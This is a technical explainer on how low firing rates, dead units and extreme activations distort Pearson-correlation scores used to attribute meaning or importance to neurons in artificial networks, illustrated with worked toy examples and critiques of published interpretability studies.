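# How sparse activation and outliers distort correlation-based neuron attribution in neural networks

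## What neuron attribution measures and what can distort it

Neuron attribution is the attempt to determine what a single neuron in an artificial neural network represents, or how much it affects the network's output. A network turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer is a list of numbers that depend on the previous layer, and a neuron is one position in such a list. GPT2-medium, a language model that is small by present standards, has 98,304 neurons, according to *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). That is too many to inspect by hand, so researchers run the network on a sample of inputs, record each neuron's values, and reduce them to a score.

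Correlation is a popular score because it can be computed from recorded values alone, without intervening on the network. However, it depends on the sample as well as on the neuron. If a neuron is active on only three inputs out of ten thousand, those three largely determine its score. If one input produces a value a thousand times the usual size, that input alone may determine the score. In either case, a change in the sample can shift the score substantially even though the neuron still computes the same function.

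### One unit, six pictures

A unit is any single number inside a network whose value depends on the input. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use the word for neurons, channels of image networks, and features of sparse autoencoders (described below). The probe set is the set of inputs on which a researcher records the unit's value. The six animals in the following table come from one of their examples, but the numbers are invented.

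| Picture | Shows a pet (c) | Pre-activation (z) | Activation (a) | Rest of the network (b) | Output (y = 2a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dog | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Cat | 1 | −1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Second dog | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Bear | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Monkey | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flamingo | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pre-activation z is a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer. The network then applies a nonlinearity, here the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The result is the activation, a = max(0, z). The unit fires on a picture if its activation is above zero, and its firing rate p is the fraction of the probe set on which it fires, here 2/6 or about 0.33. The output y is the network's score for the class "pet". The unit adds 2a to that score, and the rest of the network adds b.

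Many current language models use a smoother nonlinearity than ReLU. In the LLaMA family, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms, so it can be positive or negative and is rarely exactly zero. A firing rate for such a neuron means little without a stated threshold for firing.

### Three questions under one name

Researchers use "attribution" for at least three questions: which inputs drive a unit, how the unit affects the output, and whether two units have the same function. A unit can score high on one and low on another, so it helps to work out each one using the table.

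Take what drives the unit. The usual score is the Pearson correlation between its activation and a label such as "shows a pet", over the n inputs of the probe set:

$$r(a,c)=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

The numerator is the covariance, that is, the average product of the two deviations from the mean. The denominator divides out the two standard deviations, which confines r to the range from −1 to 1. In the table the mean activation is 1 and the mean label 0.5. The six products of deviations are 1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the covariance is 3/6 = 0.5. The standard deviations are 1.53 and 0.5, and r = 0.5/(1.53 × 0.5) = 0.65. The same sum on the pre-activations gives 0.75. ReLU has erased the difference between the cat at −1 and the flamingo at −2, and that difference was evidence that the unit tracks pets. (For a dead unit, one that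 never fires, σ_a is zero and the formula has no value at all.)

What the unit does to the output calls for a sensitivity measure, a score of how far the output moves when the unit changes. There are two main ways to get one. The gradient ∂y/∂a is the rate at which the output changes for a very small change in the activation; many researchers multiply it by the activation, which yields a ∂y/∂a, or gradient times activation. Ablation replaces the activation outright and records the difference:

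$$\Delta = y(a)-y(a')$$

where a′ is zero, the unit's mean over the probe set, or its value on some other input. Set the unit to zero on the first dog and the output falls from 9 to 1, so Δ = 8. Over the six pictures the effects are 8, 0, 4, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 2. Ablation to the mean behaves differently. It puts a value of 1 where the flamingo had 0 and so raises the flamingo's score by 2, although the unit had been silent there.

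The gradient in the table is 2 on every picture, and gradient times activation exactly matches the effect of ablation to zero, but only because y is linear in a. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives an example where the two measures differ. A unit with value 2 feeds an output that cannot rise above 1 (the paper's formula has a maximum where its own description requires a minimum). A small change in the unit does not change the output, so the gradient and gradient times activation are both 0, but ablating the unit to zero removes the whole output.

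A unit's correlation with the label also doesn't show how the unit affects the output. Suppose the network had a second copy of the unit with the same activations but an outgoing weight of 0 instead of 2. Its correlation with "shows a pet" would still be 0.65, but ablating it would not change the output for any picture. Some methods therefore start by intervening on neurons. *NEAT* (2025) looks for the "concept neurons" of a language model by deactivating one neuron at a time and ranking the neurons by how much this changes the likelihood of words representative of the concept.

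Dhamdhere and colleagues also measured how well various scores agree with ablation in an Inception image classifier. For each of 100 pictures, they took the ten filters (groups of units that apply one detector across the picture) that a given score ranked highest, ablated them one at a time, and correlated the score with the drop in the class score. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance (their own measure, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one), and 0.07 for activation alone. They warn that ablating filters one at a time is much like taking a discrete gradient, which favors gradient times activation. The 0.07 may understate the agreement for activation, because the test covered only the ten filters with the largest activations, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower a correlation. Still, such a low figure hardly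 supports using the size of an activation as a measure of importance.

Whether two units do the same job depends on whether we compare their activations or their effects on the output. Suppose that the 6 in the cat's row comes entirely from another unit, which has activation 3 on the cat and 0 elsewhere, and the same outgoing weight of 2. The two units never fire together, and the correlation between their activations is −0.29. But each adds 2 to the "pet" score for every increase of 1 in its activation, so they are interchangeable in their effect on the output.

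Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call these the upstream and the downstream view. Their upstream scores include the absolute covariance of two units' activations. One of their downstream scores multiplies the gradients of the output with respect to each unit and averages over inputs. Each of these two scores can be normalised by dividing it by the square root of the product of the units' scores with themselves. For the two pet units, the normalised covariance is 0.29 and the normalised gradient score is 1, the highest possible value. Lange and colleagues trained 249 usable networks on handwritten digits and grouped the units of each layer by eight such scores, expecting broadly consistent results. The groupings mostly agreed within the upstream scores and within the downstream scores, but hardly at all between the two. This gap was already present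 in untrained networks, and training narrowed it slightly. The disagreement comes from how the scores are defined, but its size may not carry over to a language model, because these were small networks on an easy task.

### Who uses correlation, and for what

The simplest use of correlation is to rank neurons. In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) append a few trained vectors to each prompt and record every feed-forward neuron at those positions. They then correlate each neuron's activation with either a label, such as whether the question requires spatial reasoning, or the model's error on the example. Using the error alone, they found a neuron whose lowest activations occurred on multiplication questions that a person could answer from the last digit. They leave open whether the neurons they find have any causal effect. *The Transfer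 Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) uses 5,000 sentences to rank neurons by the correlation ratio between their activation and the sentence's language. This ratio is related to Pearson correlation but works with categories.

Researchers also correlate neurons with other neurons to find counterparts in separately trained networks. *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early example, recorded units on 5,000 images and used correlation because the joint distributions of activations appeared simple enough for it to suffice. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared five GPT-2 models using excess correlation, which is a neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another model, minus its highest correlation after a random rotation of that model's layer. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, about 1.3 percent, had an excess above 0.5. The paper gives no principled reason for that cut-off.

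The cut-off matters a good deal. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the exercise on five smaller models over 5 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). At the last checkpoint, 11.3 percent of neurons passed a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7 percent passed 0.5 and 2.4 percent passed 0.6. They report that setting the universal neurons to zero shifted the model's predictions greatly, while doing the same to "all" the non-universal neurons shifted them minimally. Taken literally, this means that zeroing about 94 percent of the neurons hardly disturbs the model, which is difficult to believe. To show that universal neurons matter more, the comparison needs a control group of stated and equal size.

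Correlation is also used to grade verbal descriptions of neurons. A model predicts a neuron's activations from its description, and the grade is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Oikarinen and colleagues trace this practice in language models to work by Bills and others in 2023, and *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends it to models that process images as well as text.

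The most recent use concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that rewrites one layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature matches a single concept. Any one input involves only a few of the many concepts the layer can represent, so the features are meant to fire rarely, and the SAE's training or design keeps most of them at zero. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) discusses a configuration that lets at most 64 of 8,192 features fire on an input, so the average firing rate cannot exceed 0.8 percent.

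*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) selects among such features by Pearson correlation. It runs a language model on a benchmark, records the SAE features while the model generates its answers, and correlates each feature with whether the answer was correct. From each layer, it takes the feature with the highest positive correlation. It then steers the model by adding that feature's direction to the layer during generation, scaled by the feature's mean activation on correct answers. This intervention tests whether the features selected by correlation have any effect.

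On Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, steering raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 52.2 to 55.5 percent. The refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 46.6 to 73.8 percent, though with only 108 examples it varied by about 9 points between random seeds. Average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 54.4 to 40.3 percent, with enormous variation. When Cho and colleagues shuffled the correctness labels or picked features at random as controls, MMLU accuracy dropped to about 6 percent. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so these controls evidently broke the model's answers, although Cho and colleagues describe the result as near chance. The unsteered 52.2 percent is the fairer comparison. They also report that feature selection becomes stable only at around 4,000 examples.

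### Three kinds of extreme value

When a neuron fires rarely, any correlation with its activation depends on a few inputs. Extreme values can have the same effect. The term "outlier" can refer to at least three different things.

The simplest kind of outlier comes from a single input, such as a picture or sentence, that activates an otherwise ordinary unit far more than any other input does. The high value may be a genuine strong response or the result of a corrupted file. Removing that input from the probe set makes the unit's recorded activations look normal again.

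Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe massive activations as values, often several orders of magnitude above the typical scale, that appear in a few channels of a few tokens. The affected channels spike together in nearly fixed proportions, and only in intermediate layers. One or two early blocks add the values, and late blocks cancel them by adding their negatives. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), the affected tokens are the first in the sequence or others with little semantic importance. Because first tokens are affected, a probe set of ordinary text will contain massive activations, and removing one odd document will not eliminate them.

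An outlier dimension is a coordinate of a layer that is large on practically every input. Simon and colleagues define it by a mean magnitude that is large relative to the variation from token to token, such as a coordinate that stays near 1,000 while its neighbours vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, use the term slightly differently. They rank all absolute activations in a layer and count a dimension as an outlier if its median activation over 50,000 text fragments falls in the top 1 percent. By that rule they find between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight language models. Their rule doesn't limit how much the values vary, so a dimension that swings widely between large and very large values meets their definition but may not meet Simon and colleagues'.

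## How a low firing rate changes a correlation coefficient

A unit that fires on one input in ten thousand will usually have a correlation near zero with the network's output, even if the output changes a lot whenever the unit fires. This follows from the formula for the Pearson correlation.

### The firing-rate formula

Suppose that a unit has only two values, h on a fraction p of the inputs and 0 on the rest. Its standard deviation is then h√(p(1−p)). Let y be any other quantity recorded on the same inputs, such as an output or a label, with standard deviation σ_y. The covariance of the two is hp(1−p) times the gap between the mean of y when the unit fires and the mean of y when it is silent. Dividing by both standard deviations cancels h and leaves

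$$r=\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\cdot\;\frac{\bar y_{\text{fires}}-\bar y_{\text{silent}}}{\sigma_y}$$

Statisticians call this the point-biserial correlation. The fraction on the right is how much higher y is, in standard deviations, when the unit fires, which is what most people have in mind when they ask whether a unit is associated with y. The square root depends only on the firing rate p. It is largest, at 0.5, when the unit fires on half of the inputs, and is close to √p for a unit that rarely fires.

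Now let the unit feed an output y = βa + ε, where ε is the contribution of the rest of the network, uncorrelated with the unit and with standard deviation s. Firing raises the output by βh on average, so

$$r=\frac{\beta h\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{\beta^2h^2\,p(1-p)+s^2}}$$

The table below assumes βh = 2s, so the unit moves the output by two standard deviations of the background each time it fires (author's calculation).

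| Firing rate p | Correlation r | Share of output variance, r² | Effect βh needed for r = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 50% | 2s |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 26% | 3.3s |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 3.8% | 10s |
| 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.40% | 32s |
| 0.0001 | 0.020 | 0.040% | 100s |

In every row, the gradient is β and ablating the unit while it fires lowers the output by 2s. The correlation still falls by a factor of 35 from the first row to the last. The unit in the last row would need an effect fifty times as large to match the correlation of the unit in the first.

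The correlation falls because y varies on inputs where the unit is silent. If y were zero whenever the unit was silent, and the background varied only when the unit fired, then with βh = 2s the correlation would rise slightly as firing became rarer, from 0.82 at p = 0.5 to 0.89 for a unit that fires very rarely. A rarely firing unit therefore tends to have low correlations with quantities that vary on every input, such as a class score, but it can still correlate highly with another unit that is silent on the same inputs.

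### Whether a low score is a mistake

The low score can be justified. The square of r is the share of the output's variance that the unit accounts for over the dataset, and for the last row of the table that share is 0.04 percent. Removing the unit would leave the output unchanged on 9,999 of 10,000 inputs. Someone who wants to predict the output on typical inputs, or to shrink the network with little effect on its output, therefore has reason to rank the unit low. Ranking by ablation effect averaged over the whole probe set would place it lower still, because that average is proportional to p rather than √p.

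The formula is right about variance, but the variance a unit explains depends on the dataset as well as the unit. For example, a unit that fires on Welsh text would have a correlation of 0.02 with the output it drives on a probe set in which one passage in ten thousand is Welsh, and 0.71 on a probe set that is half Welsh. The defence therefore holds to the extent that the probe set resembles the inputs the researcher cares about, and a low score doesn't show that a unit does little when it is active.

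A researcher can estimate the effect per firing from the same recordings with a linear regression of y on a. The slope is the covariance divided by the variance of a, and in the model above it equals β at any firing rate. However, the estimate is noisy when the neuron rarely fires. The standard error of the estimated effect βh is about s/√(np), so with 10,000 inputs and p = 0.0001 it is about s, half the size of the effect.

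### The ceiling for a rare unit and a common concept

The defence is weaker when y is a label and the question is what the unit detects. Suppose that a unit fires on a fraction p₁ of inputs, always inside a concept that is present on a larger fraction p₂. It makes no false alarms. The label averages 1 when the unit fires and (p₂−p₁)/(1−p₁) when it is silent, and the point-biserial formula then gives the highest correlation that the pair can reach:

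$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

If a concept is present in 10 percent of inputs and a unit fires on 0.1 percent, always when the concept is present, their correlation cannot exceed 0.095. The unit might, for example, detect dachshunds perfectly but be scored against the label "dog". The same limit applies to a ReLU unit whose activation varies in strength, and the variation lowers the correlation further. If the strengths follow an exponential distribution, the correlation is only 0.067 (author's calculation).

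This is an old result in statistics. *Network constraints on the mixing patterns of binary node metadata* (2019) derives the same ceiling for yes-or-no attributes of graph nodes. Geneticists encounter it when they use r² between two places on the genome to judge whether a marker can stand in for an unmeasured variant. *Windfalls and pitfalls* points out that the maximum of that r² is typically less than 1 and depends on how common the variants are.

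The correlation also has a lower limit. *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026) proves both the upper and lower limits for two yes-or-no variables. For the unit and concept described above, the lower limit is −0.011. Two units that rarely fire, and never fire together, will therefore have almost the same correlation as two unrelated units. In *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, the correlations between simulated neurons across 30,000 natural images cluster near zero, and their distribution is cut off on the left because a pair that is never active together has the lowest possible correlation.

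Statisticians disagree about whether these limits make correlation a poor measure for yes-or-no data. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) shows that the correlation between two events can reach both −1 and 1 only if each event has a probability of 0.5, and concludes that it is not a particularly useful measure for events. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), a textbook for actuaries, acknowledges the limits but considers Pearson correlation a good choice for such data. Its reason is that the square of the correlation yields the chi-square statistic, which is the standard way to test whether two yes-or-no variables are related.

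The dachshund unit fires on ten of 10,000 inputs, and its correlation of 0.095 corresponds to a chi-square value of about 90, where 3.84 is enough for significance at the 5 percent level. The chi-square approximation is poor with so few firings, but a direct calculation leads to the same conclusion, because ten random firings would all land inside a concept that covers 10 percent of inputs only about once in ten billion tries. A correlation of 0.095 can therefore be overwhelming evidence that a unit and a concept are related, even though it is a poor measure of how well they match. On this reading, the textbook is right about testing for a relationship, and *Measuring Dependence between Events* is right about measuring its strength.

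One way to correct for the ceiling is to divide the coefficient by it. *Sharp Lower and Upper Bounds for the Covariance of Bounded Random Variables* (2021) cites E. E. Cureton's 1959 note on this ratio. *Loss Data Analytics* offers the odds ratio as an alternative, which is infinite when the coefficient is at its ceiling, whatever the two rates are. However, both measures reach their maximum for a unit that has fired only once, if the concept was present when it fired.

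The ceiling matters most when researchers compare units that have different firing rates. CorrSteer, the steering method of Cho and colleagues, selects SAE features by their correlation with correct answers. Suppose a model answers 52.2 percent of questions correctly, as theirs did on MMLU before steering. A feature that fires on 0.8 percent of the questions, and only on ones the model gets right, has a correlation of at most 0.086 with correctness. A second feature fires on 40 percent of the questions, and the model gets 60 percent of those right, against 47 percent of the others. If both features are either on or off, the second has a correlation of 0.13. It therefore ranks above the first, although the first is a more reliable sign of a correct answer (author's calculation).

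### The same dependence in biological neurons

Correlation depends on firing rate in biological neurons too. These neurons send out brief pulses, called spikes, and researchers often correlate the spike counts of two neurons over short stretches of time. For *Correlation between neural spike trains increases with firing rate* (2007), de la Rocha, Doiron and colleagues gave correlated inputs to pairs of unconnected cortical neurons outside the body. The correlation of the output spikes rose with the firing rate even when the correlation of the inputs stayed fixed.

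The likely cause is the threshold. A neuron spikes only if its input drives its voltage high enough, so its spikes don't distinguish between inputs that fall short, just as ReLU maps all negative pre-activations to zero. Thresholding has the same effect on two units whose pre-activations are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. If we record only whether each unit exceeds its threshold, and both fire on half of the inputs, the correlation between their firings is 0.33. It falls to 0.12 when each fires on 1 percent of inputs, and to 0.023 at 0.01 percent (author's calculation). The ceiling on the correlation doesn't explain this drop, because the two units have equal firing rates and their correlation could in principle reach 1.

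In *Universal properties of correlation transfer in integrate-and-fire neurons*, Shea-Brown, Josić and colleagues (2007) analyzed a simple model neuron whose voltage builds up with its input and resets after every spike. For weakly correlated inputs, the output correlation is the input correlation multiplied by a factor S, the correlation susceptibility. At low to moderate firing rates, S rises with the rate. It depends almost entirely on the geometric mean of the two neurons' rates, and hardly at all on how irregular their spikes are. When they paired a neuron firing at 0.47 spikes per unit of time with one firing at 0.047, S was 0.55 to within 1 percent for every combination of regular and irregular firing they tried. If the model neuron needs a pause after each spike, S instead falls towards zero at very high rates.

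In most recordings from living animals, correlations also rise with firing rate. In *Five key factors determining pairwise correlations in visual cortex*, Schulz, Sahani and Carandini (2015) analysed 22,705 pairs of neurons in anesthetised cats and found that correlations increased markedly with firing rate. The mathematical limits on correlations between yes-or-no variables also widen as the rate grows, but the researchers ruled this out as the explanation because the measured correlations were much closer to zero than the limits. Before studying most of the other influences, they divided the correlations by the average value expected from the firing rates alone. *Fast-local and slow-global neural ensembles in the mouse brain* likewise reports stronger correlations at higher rates, both within and between brain regions.

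However, some studies of living brains found that correlations depended little or not at all on firing rate. The wiring between neurons may partly explain this. Barreiro and Ly (2017), in *When do correlations increase with firing rates in recurrent networks?*, simulated networks of connected neurons and saw a positive relationship between correlation and firing rate emerge when the excitatory connections were stronger.

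Schulz and colleagues measured how two neurons vary together when the same stimulus is repeated, whereas an artificial unit normally has the same activation every time it receives the same input. Attribution studies correlate activations across different inputs. A threshold affects correlations in artificial networks too, but the size of the effect in a cat's visual cortex does not carry over to them.

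### Units that fire once or not at all

The results so far hold even with unlimited data. On a finite probe set of n inputs, a unit fires np times on average, so a unit with p = 0.0001 is expected to fire once in 10,000 inputs. If the inputs are independent, the chance that it never fires is (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 37 percent. The chance that it fires exactly once is also about 37 percent, and the chance that it fires two or more times is about 26 percent. If it never fires, the unit is dead on this probe set and its correlation is undefined.

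For a unit that fires exactly once, the firing rate in the sample is 1/n, and the point-biserial formula reduces to

$$r=\frac{z}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

where z is the standardised value of the other variable on that one input, that is, its distance from the mean in standard deviations. The strength of the firing has dropped out. One of the two pet units in the earlier example was active only on the cat. The other unit's activation there was 0, which is 0.65 standard deviations below its mean of 1, and −0.65/√5 gives the correlation of −0.29 between them. It would be −0.29 whether the activation on the cat was 3 or 3,000.

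With 10,000 inputs, the denominator is almost exactly 100. If a class score is three standard deviations above its mean on the input that activates the unit, then r = 0.03. Few quantities have values much more than three standard deviations from their mean, so almost every correlation of such a unit is within a few hundredths of zero.

The exception is another unit that fires only once, for which r can take only two values. If it fires on the same input, its standardised value there is √(n−1), and r is exactly 1. If it fires on a different input, r is −1/(n−1), or −0.0001. For two on-off units that each fire twice and share one firing, r is just under 0.5. Low firing rates thus push most correlations towards zero and a few towards one, and in both cases the score is weak evidence of what the units compute.

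The few perfect scores are a problem for anyone who searches for the best match. Suppose two networks each have 1,000 units that each fire on only one input, chosen at random from a probe set of 10,000. Among the million possible pairs, about 100 will have a correlation of exactly 1 by chance, and about 95 units in one network will have at least one perfect match in the other (author's calculation). The number may well be higher in practice, since a single odd input, such as a page of garbled characters, can activate many rare units at once.

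*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* uses a control that subtracts the best correlation found after a random rotation of the other network's layer. This control would not remove these pairs. The rotation mixes that network's units together, so the chance partner that fires only once no longer exists as a separate unit. The control correlation is therefore low, and the excess correlation stays close to 1.

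A larger probe set reduces the sampling problem but does not raise the low correlation. On the 5 million tokens that Nandan and colleagues used, a unit with p = 0.0001 would fire about 500 times, and its correlation with the output in the firing-rate example would settle near 0.02. Those 500 firings can also provide less evidence than 500 independent ones, because they may all come from a few documents, and tokens from the same document resemble each other.

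### Matching units between networks

*Convergent Learning* shows how these effects can enter a real comparison. Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers of the AlexNet type, a 2012 design, from different random starting points. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65 to 58.84 percent. The researchers used the 5,000 images mentioned earlier to plot example pairs, but they computed the correlations over the full validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For convolutional layers, they included every position in each image.

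Li and colleagues then matched units between networks in two ways. The first pairs each unit with the most correlated unit in the other network, so several units may share a partner. The second uses each partner only once and maximises the sum of the correlations. Even when units could share a partner, the proportion with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 was 17 percent in the first convolutional layer, 37 percent in the second, 63 percent in the third, 92 percent in the fourth and 75 percent in the fifth. Li and colleagues conclude that some features are specific to one network, but add that the best one-to-one match may miss a feature that the other network spreads over several units.

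Correlation was chosen because it ignores the scale of activations, which is sensible since scale varies between networks. In the second layer, a unit that responds to horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in one network, while similar units in two others averaged 27.2 and 26.9. But the average of an on-off unit is ph, where p is the fraction of inputs on which it fires and h is its activation when it does, so a higher average can mean stronger firing or more frequent firing. Multiplying every activation by 4.5 leaves a correlation unchanged, but firing 4.5 times as often can change it. If the whole difference came from frequency, and both on-off units fired on few inputs, their correlation could not exceed about 0.47, which is below the 0.5 threshold, even if one unit's firings all fell within the other's. Real activations vary in strength, so the true limit for these units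 may be different.

Standardising a unit does not remove the dependence on firing rate either. After standardisation, each firing of an on-off unit has the value √((1−p)/p), where p is the fraction of inputs on which it fires. This value is 1 for a unit that fires half the time and about 100 for one that fires on one input in ten thousand. All units then have the same variance, but the rare unit's variance comes almost entirely from a few very large values.

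As a check, Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's. They estimated it from 60,000 random samples, using bins that each held 5 percent of a unit's values, plus a bin for values near zero. The results were qualitatively the same, and seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer did not change. They took this as a sign that correlation is adequate.

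The check is less reassuring for units that rarely fire, because mutual information also depends on firing rate. For two on-off units, it cannot exceed the uncertainty about whether the rarer one fires. This limit is 1 bit if that unit fires with probability 0.5, 0.08 bits at 0.01 and 0.0015 bits at 0.0001. Two identical units that fire once in ten thousand inputs therefore have a correlation of 1 but almost no mutual information. The bins are also too coarse. If a unit fires on less than 5 percent of the samples, all its firings fall into one bin, and the calculation ignores differences in their strength. Agreement on the best pairs in the first layer is also weak evidence about rarely firing units, because that layer consists mostly of edge and colour detectors, which probably fire often.

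The published results can't settle whether rare firing explains the 92 percent of unmatched units in the fourth layer. The supplement plots average activations, which differ by one or two orders of magnitude within a layer, and notes that the least active units of the second layer seem to respond to "rare specific concepts". It gives no firing rates and does not discuss units that never fire. Sampling error is unlikely to be the main problem, because a map of 13 by 13 positions over tens of thousands of pictures yields millions of values per unit. The cause could still be a mismatch in firing rates or a real difference between the networks. Reporting each unit's firing rate next to its best correlation would help distinguish them.

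Some recent work matches units without Pearson correlation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate a layer of a language model, and tests whether some of their features are copies of the model's neurons. For each feature paired with a neuron, it measures how well a threshold on the neuron's activation predicts whether the feature fires on a token. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the neuron's activation is higher on a random token where the feature fires than on a random token where it doesn't. The median AUC was at least 0.977, after flipping the scores of features that match a neuron's negative side.

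The AUC does not depend on how often the feature fires. In the firing-rate example, the AUC for predicting a firing from the output would be 0.92 in every row of the table if the background is normally distributed. However, a high AUC is compatible with many false alarms when the feature is rare. If a feature fires on 0.1 percent of tokens, and a threshold catches 95 percent of its firings and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other tokens, then 98 percent of the flagged tokens are false alarms. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* therefore also tests the opposite direction by measuring how highly the neuron ranks in its layer when the feature fires. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, the neuron's median rank was 12 when its feature was the most active one on the token, and about 250 when the feature was the 32nd most active.

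## Dead and near-dead units: causes, counts and undefined scores

The correlation of a dead unit is undefined, but other measures still give it a score, and these scores can conflict. Suppose training lowers the bias of the pet unit from the first example by 5 (the bias is a constant that the unit adds to its weighted sum). Its pre-activations on the six pictures drop to −1, −6, −3, −6, −7 and −7, and ReLU sets them all to zero. The table compares the unit before and after this change (author's calculation).

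| Measure | Original unit | Dead unit |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of activation with "shows a pet" | 0.65 | 0/0 |
| Correlation of pre-activation with "shows a pet" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gradient of output with respect to activation | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient of output with respect to pre-activation, average | 0.67 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation, average | 2 | 0 |
| Effect of ablation to zero, average | 2 | 0 |

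The output is still y = 2a + b, so its gradient with respect to the activation is still 2. If a researcher forced the activation up to 1, the "pet" score would rise by 2, but none of the six pictures raises it above 0. The gradients with respect to the pre-activation and every incoming weight are 0, because the chain rule multiplies the 2 by the slope of ReLU, which is 0 for negative values. Ablating the unit to zero, to its mean or to its value on another picture changes nothing, because all of these values are 0.

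The pre-activation correlation stays at 0.75 because subtracting a constant from every value leaves a correlation unchanged. The unit still separates pets from other animals before the nonlinearity, but it passes none of that information to the next layer. Ranking units by this correlation, or by the gradient with respect to the activation, could therefore put a unit near the top that has no effect on the network's output for any input in the probe set.

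### What code does with an undefined score

In floating-point arithmetic, 0/0 gives a missing value, usually written NaN ("not a number"). A researcher can keep the missing value, replace it with zero, prevent it by adding a small constant to the denominator, or remove dead units beforehand. The choice matters when many units are dead. The table below is for an invented layer of 1,000 units, of which 700 are dead, 150 have a correlation of 0.2 and 150 have a correlation of −0.2 (author's calculation).

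| Treatment of dead units | Mean absolute correlation | Place of dead units in a ranking from highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the missing value | Missing | Depends on the sorting routine |
| Replace it with zero | 0.06 | 151st to 850th |
| Add a small constant to the denominator | 0.06 | 151st to 850th |
| Remove the dead units | 0.20 | None |

A dead unit's score is easy to notice if it is left as a missing value, but some sorting routines treat missing values as larger than any number, so the "top ten" units can all be dead. Replacing the score with zero makes the dead unit easier to overlook, because a unit that fires often but is unrelated to the label also scores zero. Removing dead units avoids this confusion, but the average then describes only the live units. Two layers with the same average could have very different numbers of live units, so a report should give the number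 removed alongside the average.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, encountered this problem with a related score, the class selectivity index. They average a unit's activation over the pictures of each class and compute

$$SI=\frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}+\epsilon}$$

where μ_max is the largest class average, μ_−max is the mean response to the other classes, and ε is 10⁻⁷, a constant that prevents division by zero when a unit is dead. The index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to all classes, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. A dead unit scores 0. But if it fires on a single picture out of 1,000 in its class, with an activation of 1, then μ_max is 0.001 and the index is 0.9999 (author's calculation). One firing is enough to move the unit from one end of the scale to the other.

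Leavitt and Morcos describe a unit that fires on only ten pictures, all of cats. Its selectivity index is 1. An alternative measure is the share of the 1,000 pictures with the highest activations that belong to the most common class among them. For this unit the share is 0.11, barely above the minimum of 0.1 for ten classes, because 990 of the 1,000 pictures do not activate it.

In their main experiments, Leavitt and Morcos trained image classifiers with an added loss term that rewards or penalises selectivity. In ResNet20, a small classifier, a stronger reward did not consistently raise the network's mean selectivity. The number of dead units grew roughly in proportion to the reward, and each one counted as zero in the mean. When they excluded dead units, mean selectivity rose more consistently with the reward.

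Dead units distorted the selectivity average but were not the main cause of these networks' lost accuracy. Because a network with fewer working units has less capacity, Leavitt and Morcos tested whether dead units explained the loss by repeating the training with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative pre-activations by a fixed slope instead of setting them to zero. No dead units remained at any slope they tried, but accuracy still collapsed when the reward was strong, and even the largest slope improved it only slightly.

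However, selectivity values from the two kinds of network are hard to compare. The index requires activations of zero or more, so the paper first subtracts the minimum activation for leaky ReLU. A unit that averages 1 on one class and 0 on the others has an index of 1. If the minimum is −0.5, subtracting it adds 0.5 to every value and lowers the index to 0.5 (author's calculation).

### How much silence proves

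A unit can be dead on one probe set and alive on another. If a unit fires with probability p on each of n independent inputs, the chance that it never fires is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives an upper bound on the firing rate at 95 percent confidence (author's derivation):

$$p_{max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A unit that is silent on 10,000 inputs may still fire on up to 0.03 percent of inputs in the long run. This bound is too low if the inputs resemble each other. For example, if 20 million tokens come from 20,000 documents, and a pattern either runs through a whole document or is absent from it, the effective sample size is closer to 20,000 than to 20 million.

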